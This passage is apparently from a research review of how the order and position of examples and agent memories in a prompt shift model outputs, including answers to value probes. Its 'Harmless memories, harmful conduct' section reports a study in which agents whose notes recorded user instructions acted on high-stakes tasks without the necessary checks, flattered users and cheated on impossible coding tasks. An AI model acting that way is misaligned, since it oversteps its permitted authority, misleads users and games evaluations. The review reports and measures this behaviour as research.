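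Some order effects are clearly more than noise. Li and colleagues scored 128 random orders on one set of questions, picked the best, and tested it on new questions from the same task. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% across orders. With the chosen order, it scored 63.7% on the new questions. For Gemma 7B on the same task, the chosen order did no better than average.

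An experimenter who compares the original order with only one shuffled order may find the same large difference every time, even with many runs or more probes, and still not know whether the original order is special.

The example orders that worked best on one mathematics dataset gave no advantage on another. This is a weak test of whether good orders transfer, because the two datasets have different examples. Applying the same rearrangement to both alphabetical lists produces orders that share little except the positions.

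### Long prompts

An agent may have hundreds of memories, so it matters whether order effects fade as a prompt grows. They did not fade in the early experiments, where Zhao and colleagues still found large variation with 16 examples. Xiang and colleagues tested Llama-2-chat-7B on film reviews with five possible labels. The share of questions the model answered correctly by majority vote but incorrectly in at least one order rose from 56% with 4 examples to 64% with 50. The 13-billion-parameter version showed no clear trend.

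Order mattered less in much longer prompts. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that across five classification tasks, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. They argue that the model mostly looks up examples similar to the new case, and a long prompt contains several of those in any order. In support, they found that models did nearly as well when each example could attend only to nearby examples, as long as the new case could attend to all of them.

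*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports no effect of order in Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, even on reasoning tasks. Accuracy on those tasks was 65.0% with the examples in random order, and 64.1% and 64.8% with them sorted by similarity to the question, once in each direction. But each figure is an average for one way of ordering, and the random-order average would be the same if one shuffle scored 60% and another 70%.

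Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested five random orders of the same examples, each of which included a worked chain of reasoning. They found that on reasoning tasks, accuracy varied more between orders as they added examples. A repetition with newly drawn examples gave mixed results. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across orders, in percentage points.

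| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | Most tested (90 or 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Three of the four rows end higher than they start. However, a standard deviation estimated from only five orders is imprecise. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so an observed 0.83 is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 2.4. Without repeated runs of a single order, it is also unclear how much of the variation is noise.

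Chung and colleagues suggest that models learn a procedure from the examples and learn it better when the topic changes gradually. They represented each example as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measured how sharply the path from one example to the next turned. Accuracy tended to be lower for orders with sharper turns (correlation −0.55).

They then built smooth and abrupt orders of the same examples. With 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% in the smooth order and 72.7% in the abrupt one, so order can still change the score of a much more recent model by several points. With 128 examples, the gap was only 0.6 points. Across two models and two tasks, the gap grew with more examples in two cases and shrank in the other two.

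The proposed explanation for growing variance is that a long random list is more likely to contain a sharp jump somewhere. That is true, but the average sharpness should differ less between two long random lists than between two short ones. There is fairly good evidence that order effects shrink with more labelled examples, but only suggestive evidence that they grow with more worked examples.

### Which case an agent's memory resembles

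Whether a long memory makes order less important depends on the records and the probe. If the store holds hundreds of routine entries and any of several would answer the question, the task resembles classification, and order should matter less. A value probe usually requires the model to combine several records. For example, no record in the office agent's store states how important it is to tell a client about an unnoticed error, so the model has to combine the episodes involving the grateful client, the impatient manager and others, perhaps along with the agent's written reflections on them. This is closer to worked reasoning, so an experimenter should not assume that a long history will average out the order effect.

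Tasks that require a model to combine all its input can remain sensitive to order even when the input is long. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), models had to find the most common label among as many as 2,000 items. Order affected the accuracy of recent models, even though the correct answer did not depend on it. Suggesting a strategy in the prompt raised the overall accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the effect varied between order patterns.

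Agent histories also tend to have similar memories clustered together, because an agent may spend one week on a client's complaints and the next on invoices. Bertsch and colleagues tested an extreme form of clustering by grouping all examples with the same label together. This made little difference with few examples, but with 1,169 examples it cut accuracy by 25.7 points on a task with 151 labels.

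A random shuffle breaks up such clusters, so the original order's results could differ from those of every shuffle by more than the shuffles' results differ from one another, even if the agent's experiences had no lasting effect. To check for this, the experimenter can keep each cluster together and shuffle only the order of the clusters, or the memories within them. If these orders give the same results as the original, clustering is a likely explanation for the difference.

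### Causal attention as a cause

Xiang and colleagues found that causal models and full-attention models, known as prefix models, differed more in order sensitivity on film reviews than on the exam questions described in the first section. With ten examples, the causal models got 45 to 58% of the majority-correct answers wrong in at least one order, compared with 7 to 19% for the prefix models.

The most stable model, Flan-T5-XXL, got only 36% of the reviews right by majority vote, and a poor model can be stable by giving the same few answers every time. Flan-UL2 is a better comparison because it got 55% right, more than any of the causal models, and only 10% of those answers depended on order.

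Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned causal models to represent each example as they would if it came last, when it can draw on all the others. For Llama-2-chat-7B, this alone cut the order-dependent share from 57% to 27%. When they also trained the model to produce similar outputs for different orders, the share fell to 16%, with no loss of accuracy. The causal mask stayed the same, so a mask does not force a model to be this sensitive. Because the first kind of training works on the representations of the examples, its success supports the idea that much of the order sensitivity comes from those representations.

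*Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that only three patterns of attention between examples can guarantee that order has no effect. Each example must attend to all of them, only to itself, or to all except itself. The position signals must also treat every example alike. Causal attention fits none of these patterns, but the proof doesn't establish how large the resulting order effect will be.

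In their tests, existing order-insensitive designs often performed worse than ordinary causal models. Their own design encodes each example first alone and then again with the others as context. It performed better than the causal model on most tasks, so insensitivity to order doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Order Fairness* that training a model on many orders of the same input often makes its answers consistent but wrong. An agent that gives the same answer whatever the order of its memories may therefore still be using them poorly.

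### Predicting a large effect

Model size only weakly predicts order sensitivity. Li and colleagues found that sensitivity fell by almost half between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was more sensitive than the 1- and 3-billion versions. Xiang and colleagues tested models on film reviews and found the 13-billion-parameter models no more stable than the 7-billion ones. A small model can also seem stable because it can't do the task. When Lu and colleagues had models sort sentences into subjective and objective, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 showed less variation across orderings than the 175-billion version, but the smaller model performed no better than chance.

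Order sensitivity depends somewhat on the type of task, and more on the combination of model and task. In Li and colleagues' figures, it averaged about 2.3 points for classification and exam questions and 1.5 for mathematics, although some of the classification prompts also had more examples. For Llama 3 8B, it was 8.8 points when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics and 1.0 when sorting news into four. Without the encyclopedia task, the model's average would drop from 2.8 points to 1.8. A pilot on the same model with different probes is therefore a poor substitute for a baseline on the probes themselves.

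When Xiang and colleagues chose the examples most similar to each question, accuracy improved slightly, but the answers depended on order about as much as before. The arrangement of the examples is a more useful warning sign than their quality. Before running anything, an experimenter can check for a run of similar items at the end of the prompt, or for similar items grouped together in a long one. The next section covers how the influence of a single memory changes with its position in a long prompt.

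All these experiments use questions that have a right answer, so they are a limited guide to how order affects answers about values. When a review is plainly positive, its text keeps the answer stable, and reordering the examples mostly affects unclear cases. A value probe contains no comparable evidence for a particular rating. If the office agent is nearly undecided between 3 and 4, a small shift in probability could change its rating, but if training has given it a firm answer of 5, the order of four memories may make no difference. A standard deviation of 2 points in accuracy therefore can't be used to predict the spread on a five-point value scale.

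## How a memory's position in a long context changes its influence

Language models often make better use of material at the start or end of a long prompt than of the same material in the middle. The advantage at the start is called primacy and the one at the end recency. Both terms come from psychology, where people who hear a list of words tend to recall the first and last ones best. If a model shows both effects, its accuracy follows a U shape as the relevant item moves through the prompt. The dip is known as the lost-in-the-middle effect.

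A shuffle can therefore produce a position effect just by moving an important memory into or out of the middle.

### The original experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested models on 2,655 real search queries, each with 20 short Wikipedia passages totaling about 3,000 tokens. One passage contained the answer. The other 19 were those a search system ranked most relevant among passages without the answer. The experiment varied the answer passage's position in the list and kept the question at the end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

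| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo got 56.1% right with no passages, slightly better than when it was given passages with the answer in 10th place. Its 22-point gap between the best and worst answer positions became the best-known result, but the gap was only about 4 points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B showed little recency effect. Even in 2023, the size and shape of the curve depended heavily on the model.

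The other passages were sorted by relevance, so a model might have learned to favor the top of the list. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled them and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy was still U-shaped across positions, but slightly lower at the start and slightly higher elsewhere.

### Models in 2026

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Order Matters*, repeated the 20-passage test on much newer models. These ranged from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion, and included GPT-5.2. The study put the answer in the same five places and used 500 questions in each language. The table gives the gap between the best and worst place in percentage points, with extended reasoning off.

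| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Some of these gaps may be noise, because the best of five scores will beat the worst even if position makes no difference. Suppose that a share d of the answers differs at random between any two places, and that there are n questions. The average gap between best and worst is then

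expected gap ≈ 2.33 × √(d / 2n).

With n = 500 and d = 8%, this comes to 2.1 points, the same as the English result for GPT-5.2. For it to reach the smallest model's 6.8 points, 85% of answers would have to differ, so that model's result is almost certainly real. Li and colleagues also found a U-shaped pattern in most of the models, which random changes would be unlikely to produce so consistently.

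The test was also easier than the original in one respect, because the other 19 passages were picked at random from the same dataset instead of being relevant to the question but lacking the answer. This probably explains only part of the improvement, since Liu and colleagues found that their models still struggled when the other passages were random.

Reasoning at length before answering further flattened the curves of both DeepSeek models. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of them and missed the most relevant passage in 28%. Reasoning thus seems to help partly because the model compares passages before it answers.

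The order of answer options can matter more than the order of passages. Moving the correct option among the four letters of a multiple-choice question made DeepSeek-V4's English score vary by 8.1 points when it answered directly and by 1.5 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. GPT-5.2's Chinese score varied by 20.8 points even with that instruction. A value probe with lettered options therefore needs a fixed or balanced option order, whether or not the memories are shuffled.

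Other recent experiments found much larger effects of position, or curves with a different shape. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) moved the task itself, a school mathematics problem, into the middle of 8,000 tokens of filler. Accuracy was 4% for a Qwen model, 22% for MiMo-v2-Flash and 40% for Kimi k2.5. With a second copy at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. The value probe should therefore come after the memories in every arm.

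*Lost at the End* (2026) reports primacy without recency in questions about pictures and text. Accuracy was 45.2% when the relevant item came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, most models were best at filling in a missing sentence when it belonged in the middle, perhaps because they relied on surface cues. An experimenter therefore cannot use a single curve of accuracy by position to correct the results of a shuffle.

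### How the curve changes as the context fills

Early studies disagreed about whether the lost-in-the-middle effect existed at all in very long prompts. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that what mattered was how much of the context window a prompt filled:

relative length = tokens in the prompt / tokens in the context window.

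They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained a short relevant text at the start, in the middle or at the end, with irrelevant text filling between 6% and 100% of the window. The measures were simple differences in accuracy:

primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle.

The dip in the middle was clearest in prompts that filled up to about half the context window. In longer prompts, the primacy effect fell steeply while the recency effect persisted, so the U-shaped performance curve became a slope rising toward the end. In a full window, Llama-3-70B did best when the relevant text was at the end, worse when it was in the middle, and worst when it was at the start.

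An agent's history may pass through both stages as it grows. Forty memories of 100 tokens each take up 4,000 tokens, which is half of an 8,000-token window, 3% of a 128,000-token window and 0.4% of a million-token window. The first memory could have an advantage early in the agent's life and lose it later, even if the order of memories never changes. A value probe would then show drift caused by prompt length, so both arms should have the same prompt length at every probe.

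Relative length may not fully explain the effect of position. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with context windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Their 20 passages filled roughly 70% of the smaller window and less than 20% of the larger, yet the two curves were almost identical, with strong primacy in both. OpenAI may have run the same underlying model under both names, in which case the advertised window would be a poor guide to the window that determines the position effect.

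Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning question with a question about one of the facts it required. Llama-3.1-70B answered 76% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the fact right and 42% when it got the fact wrong. Position mattered much less when the model got the fact right. They concluded that position bias in reasoning comes largely from failures to find the facts. All the questions had two possible answers, so the model got some of the facts right by guessing.

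### Why position matters

One explanation is that the U exists before a model has learned anything. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, starts from a model with random weights, in which each token on average spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. With four tokens, the fourth takes a quarter of its new content from each. In the next layer it again takes a quarter from each, but tokens 2 and 3 now contain some of token 1 as well. After two layers, the shares of tokens 1 to 4 in the final token are

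0.52, 0.27, 0.15, 0.06.

This is primacy, and it comes from the causal mask. For a long prompt and H layers, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 at the start, 1 at the end) is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

which becomes more concentrated at the start as H grows.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. If the old representation and the attention result each get half the weight, the shares after two layers become

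0.26, 0.19, 0.16, 0.39.

Chowdhury found the same U shape in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 models, and it did not change when Qwen2's rotary position signals were removed. The shape persisted in the trained Qwen2-0.5B.

In an untrained model, the right-hand side of this U is only the very last token, which in an agent's prompt is the end of the probe and not the last memory. Among the tokens before it, influence falls from left to right, so the memory nearest the probe would have the least influence. Chowdhury observed that training spreads the last token's advantage over the final 10 to 15% of the prompt. With 40 memories of 100 tokens each and a 50-token probe, that would cover roughly the last four to six memories. The recency effect that matters to a shuffled-memory experiment is therefore at least partly learned.

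Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, apply similar reasoning to trained models. They describe each layer as a mixture,

R = (1 − λ) × (keep the token's content) + λ × (mix in content through attention),

and multiply the mixtures of all layers to get the total influence of each position. Three forces compete. The causal mask shifts influence toward the start, a smaller λ keeps it near the end, and position signals that favour nearby tokens also shift it toward the end. In the four-token example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the last token's share from 0.39 to 0.72.

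The researchers measured λ in each layer of ten trained models and compared the predicted curve with each token's actual influence, which they estimated from how much a small change to the token would alter the model's prediction. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between the two curves was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.62 for a version without residual connections, the setting in which *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* derived a preference for early positions. When the team strengthened or weakened attention in six models, primacy and recency changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. Because λ was measured in trained models, the good fit doesn't rule out that training helped shape the curve.

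In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose instead that models adapt to what their training requires them to retrieve. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order, a task that makes every position equally important, recalled nearly everything but tended to begin with the first items. Models that had to recall only the last one to seven items showed a recency effect. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed a U-shaped recall curve, favoring the start and end of the list. The larger Llama-3.2 1B, trained on both tasks, still recalled almost the whole list but began from either end.

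Architecture also matters. T5, a full-attention model, showed no primacy on the whole-list task, while an older type of network that reads strictly in sequence did. Disrupting attention sinks, early tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, removed primacy and hardly affected recall of the last few items. It also damaged recall across the rest of the list, so attention sinks seem to do more than improve recall of the first items.

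### Where the accounts conflict

If the architecture determines the curve, every causal model should have roughly the same U-shaped curve, and changing the training data should make little difference. If retrieval demands determine it, training that rewards using the middle of the context should flatten the curve, and models trained for different tasks should have different curves.

Results from models without a causal mask support the structural account of primacy. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports that Dream-7B, a diffusion model that attends to text in both directions, found the answer at every position in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. In longer prompts, it favoured text near the response but not text at the start. The evidence from Flan-UL2, another full-attention model, is mixed. Liu and colleagues found an accuracy gap between positions of only 1.9 points within the length it was trained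 on, but on longer prompts its accuracy fell when the answer was in the middle.

*Mixing Matters* (2026) tests the role of training data in state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Swapping one large training collection for another left both ends of the curve unchanged within the margin of error. This is weak evidence against the retrieval account, because two general collections of text may place similar demands on a model. The study also found that changing the prompt template cut primacy in a transformer from 7 points to 0.5, which neither account predicts.

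*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) provides direct evidence that training changes how a fact's position affects a model's use of it. Hunyuan-A13B initially performed poorly on facts placed 30 to 80% of the way through long prompts. Further training on long texts substantially reduced the problem, with no change to the architecture.

The accounts fit together best if the architecture supplies a starting bias that training can strengthen or weaken. Chowdhury says explicitly that the bias can be overcome. Knowing a model's architecture is therefore not enough to predict how position will change a memory's influence.

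In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found that recency bias grows from layer to layer, while primacy bias is slight and fades. This appears to contradict the structural theories, in which more layers of attention shift influence toward the start. But Rahimi and colleagues measured how much the representation at each position matters in a given layer, and by the last layers, content from early tokens has already moved into later positions. An early memory can still shape the answer through those positions.

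The position profiles were almost the same for natural and scrambled text, so some preference for position exists even when the words make no sense. Shuffling memories whose order has no meaning would reveal this kind of effect.

### Where the whole block of memories stands

A memory's position also depends on where the software inserts the block that contains it. Chat models usually receive a system prompt with general instructions, followed by the user's message. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, placing an unchanged block of five solved examples at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message.

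Putting the examples at the start of the system prompt usually gave the best results. Moving the examples from before the question to after it changed more than 30% of answers in some question-answering tests without making them more accurate. Larger models were mostly more stable. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 but under 10% from the 70-billion version. The best position also varied, and on mathematics the 70-billion model did much better with the examples after the question.

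These comparisons change a memory's distance and may also change its authority, because a model may treat text in the system prompt as coming from the developer and text in the user's message as coming from the user. If one arm of an experiment stores its memories in the system prompt and the other stores them in the user's message, a difference between their results is not evidence about the order of experiences.

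### One memory in three slots

Suppose the office agent now has 40 memories. Thirty-nine are routine notes about meetings and deliveries, and the other describes a client who lost a contract because the agent kept quiet about an error. The probe is still the 1-to-5 question about telling a client of an unnoticed error. The average rating is 3.6 without the memory about the lost contract and 4.4 when it is the only memory in the prompt, so its full effect is 0.8.

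No study shows how much of this effect would remain in each slot. For a rough idea, one can borrow the curve for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which got 56.1% of questions right without any passage and 88.3% with only the right one. The share of the benefit that remains at a given position is

share = (accuracy at that position − 56.1) / (88.3 − 56.1).

If influence on the rating followed the same curve, the results would be as follows.

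| Slot of the important memory | Share of the full effect | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 4.09 |
| 20 | −7% | 3.54 |
| 40 | 22% | 3.78 |

The agent would seem to care about honesty half a point less if the memory moved from slot 1 to slot 20, even though its 40 memories were the same. With a curve as flat as GPT-5.2's in English, which had a gap of 2.1 points, the same calculation gives a difference of only 0.05.

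A random shuffle is equally likely to put the important memory in any slot. Interpolating between the five measured positions gives an average rating of about 3.7 over all slots. If the event happened first, the original order would score 4.1 and the shuffles would average about 3.7. Adding more shuffles would only make this difference look more certain. The experimenter might conclude that an early experience had shaped the agent, when the difference came only from the memory's position in the prompt. Moving that one memory while keeping the others in order would reveal the error, and a later section describes this test.

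### Finding a fact and being influenced by it

The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a memory that is harder to find also has less influence on an answer about values. In the passage experiments, the question indicates which text is relevant, and a correct answer shows that the model found it. The value probe doesn't mention the client who lost a contract or require the model to look for that memory.

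How well an agent can retrieve a memory may not match how much the memory influences it. The agent might describe the incident accurately when asked and still give the same rating as an agent without the memory. Or it might fail to say which client lost the contract, even though the episode made its answers more cautious. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) makes the related point that material in the middle of a long prompt may still be used even when it is hard to use.

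The sensitivity measurements by Chowdhury and by Herasimchyk and colleagues come closer to influence, because they don't depend on a question about a particular fact. But they measure how much a small change in a token affects the next prediction, and a large effect on the next word may not change a rating. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) offers another partial comparison, in which models picked promising materials from a long list of candidates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions, while Gemma 4 31B chose more widely. The bias was much weaker when the models received the candidates in small batches. Position can therefore strongly affect a model that has to choose which items matter, even though other models from the same year can find a named fact almost anywhere in the context.

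Reasoning may help less with value probes than with retrieval. When the prompt contains the answer to a question, a reasoning model can search for it and compare passages. With a value probe, the model may answer from its training without consulting the memories, or it may pick one memory and build its whole answer around it. In the second case, position could affect which memory it picks.

An experimenter can put the important memory in slot 1, 20 or 40 and ask a separate copy of the agent about it directly. If the agent recalls the memory equally well from all three slots but its value ratings differ between them, a failure to find the memory doesn't explain the difference.

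## How much answers about values move with context and with order

Whether an order effect on a value probe counts as large depends on how much the content of the memories affects the answers. If replacing an agent's memories changes half of its answers, an order effect of 5% is a minor problem, but if replacing them changes only 10%, the same order effect could hide the effect of content or be mistaken for it.

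### Changes caused by content

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to their context, and then asked the question again. In one task, two models from different families debated a moral dilemma or a request that one of them had answered and the other had refused. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs, DeepSeek-V3.1 44.4%, Claude-4-Sonnet 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B 24.4%.

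Reading and research had smaller effects. Six models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading long texts by political and historical figures or researching the same topics with a search agent. The share of changed answers ranged from 1.7% for GPT-5 after research to 27.2% for Grok 4 after reading.

In all these figures, a shift is a changed choice between two opposing statements. Geng and colleagues also had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and scored the change as

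aligned change = s × (second rating − first rating),

where s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. A positive score means that the model moved away from its original side. On this measure GPT-5 moved 29.2 points in the debates.

This scoring can make noise look like movement. Suppose a model answers 30 or 70 at random. Half the time the two ratings are equal and the score is 0, and the other half the rating crosses to the other side and the score is +40. The average score is +20, although the reading had no effect.

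The paper's main text doesn't describe a control arm in which the model answers the same question twice with nothing in between, which would measure how often answers change by chance. It also doesn't describe one with the text reordered, which would show how much of the shift depends on sequence. For GPT-5, the research task is a rough substitute for the first control. If its answers to the survey questions were very noisy, many would have changed after research too, but only 1.7% did, so most of its 13.5% shift after reading is probably real. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 10.1% of its answers after research and 12.2% after reading, so much of either figure could be noise.

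The shift in answers after reading does not seem to come from a few relevant sentences. When Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers with three selected conservative texts, the same share as with the full texts. These figures cover only ten survey topics. If they hold more generally, removing one memory at a time from an agent might not reveal what changed its values.

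Small changes in content have smaller effects. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas in which a model could break a moral rule and varied one detail, such as replacing strangers with the model's "family". Across 22 models, most such changes made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. These estimates are unusually free of noise from question form and option order, because the researchers averaged 60 answers per scenario over three question forms and both orders of the options. In their survey of 132 people, the same kinds of change shifted answers by 8 to 12 points.

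### Harmless memories, harmful conduct

Memories can change behavior much more than that. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and had the user tell them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about this. In a new session, they faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a large payment run, where they should have checked first.

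Without memories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of episodes. With their own notes, the rates rose to between 66 and 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and between 35 and 58% for Opus 4.7. Other harmless memories had comparable effects:

- After users had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of cases, up from 21%.
- After users had complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.
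- After legitimate repairs of outdated software tests, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of impossible programming tasks, up from 29%. Fable 5 hardly changed.

These are content effects, because Liang and colleagues compared agents with and without memories and did not reorder anything. But one of their comparisons bears on order, because some agents received the raw transcript of the chores instead of the note about them. On tasks with a single decision, the notes led to unsafe actions 4 to 20 times as often as the transcripts did, although both recorded the same events. Across five models, 93% of the notes were rated broader than the user's instruction. For example, "No need to check with me", said during a clean-up, became a standing rule in the notes.

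If shuffling the tasks changes how broadly an agent words one of its notes, the agent's later behavior could change a great deal even though it experienced the same events.

### Reversing the options in a moral choice

The most direct evidence on order comes from reversing the two options in a moral choice. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical safety, which gives 21 pairs of principles. Each model judged six sets of pairs, ranging from more to less severe, once in each option order. They then checked whether the choices in a set fitted a single ranking of the principles.

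Reversing the options changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one in 26 of 30 cases. The researchers read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so random variation between samples doesn't explain the changes.

Still, the figure sounds worse than it is, because one changed pair can be enough to change a ranking. If a share f of the pairs flips independently, all 21 stay the same with probability

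(1 − f)²¹.

Four of the 30 rankings stayed the same, which corresponds to f ≈ 9% under the formula. For GPT-5.2, the most stable model, three of six stayed the same, which corresponds to about 3%. These estimates are rough because the flips are probably not independent. Some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, harm to physical safety went from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

Averaging hides this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all sets and both orders, four of the five models produced sensible and very similar rankings. But for three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Experimenters who average value probes over several orders should therefore also report the results for each order.

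The order of a rating scale can also change answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale on attitude questions moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the office agent's 1-to-5 scale, that would be 0.8 points.

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares order effects with run-to-run noise in an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 120 personality items. 13% of the model's answers changed at least once over three runs of an unchanged questionnaire, compared with 88% over three orders of the answer options. When the model could refer to its earlier questions and answers, these figures fell to 8% and 41%, perhaps because it followed the pattern of its own replies. A history can thus make answers more consistent while also changing what they are.

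### Earlier questions and answers

When a model answers a value probe after shuffled memories, or a survey question after other questions, it has earlier material in its context. In both cases, an experimenter can test whether the order of that material affected the answer.

People's answers depend on question order too. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did after a question about Al Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) ran this kind of test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 18 pairs of survey and judgment questions. Kang entered each possible first answer into the conversation, measured the model's probabilities for the second answer, and weighted the results by the probability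 of each first answer.

Averaged over the 36 questions, the probability of a given answer changed by 29 percentage points when the question moved from first to second place, but the size of the change varied widely. It was about 5 points or less for 14 questions and more than 30 for 17. The prompt's format also changed the order effects. In one pair, the two questions' order effects added up to 1.56 out of a possible 2 with one assignment of the letters A and B to the options, and to 0.05 when Kang swapped the letters. In another pair, the sum rose from 0.01 to 1.00 when the prompt included an instruction to answer as a survey respondent.

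The results cover a single small model, and they may overstate the effect of shuffling. Moving a question from first to second place also puts another question and its answer before it, so part of the effect comes from the added text. A closer match to a shuffled-memory experiment would be to ask a third question after the same two questions and answers, in either order.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of the earlier answer by putting "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and then asking another question about the same subject. For example, the first question might be whether most politicians are honest and the second whether they are competent. Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 points in 21 of 22 open models, and by 71 points in the other, the smallest Qwen3. Some of this shift is reasonable,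 since calling a tomato a fruit is a reason to deny that it is a vegetable.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an earlier "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely in only 19% of the question pairs. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Kang used, the share was 12% when the model answered as a survey respondent and 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average score, and a later section shows how much change this can hide.

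A shuffled-memory experiment can put each value probe to a separate copy of the agent, so that no probe follows another. The agent's records may still contain its own past judgments, though, and the position of a record of the agent calling a client dishonest may matter more than the position of a note about a delivery.

### Dilemmas in sequence

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 3,302 dilemmas that unfold in five steps. In one example, someone who needs money finds a wallet, a stranger claims it, and then the stranger pulls a knife. The study compared three ways of presenting the steps: each step alone, each step with the earlier steps and the model's own earlier choices, and all five steps at once.

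They report that models mostly chose care for others when they saw each step alone, and held rigidly to one principle when they saw all five together. When the context included the earlier steps and choices, the models adapted more while remaining coherent. In that condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference score for fairness rose from 0.026 at the first step to 0.182 at the last. Scores run from −0.5 to 0.5 according to how often a model chooses a value when it is offered, so the model chose fairness about 16 percentage points more often by the last step. Preference for care was more stable, staying between 0.13 and 0.24 in all models.

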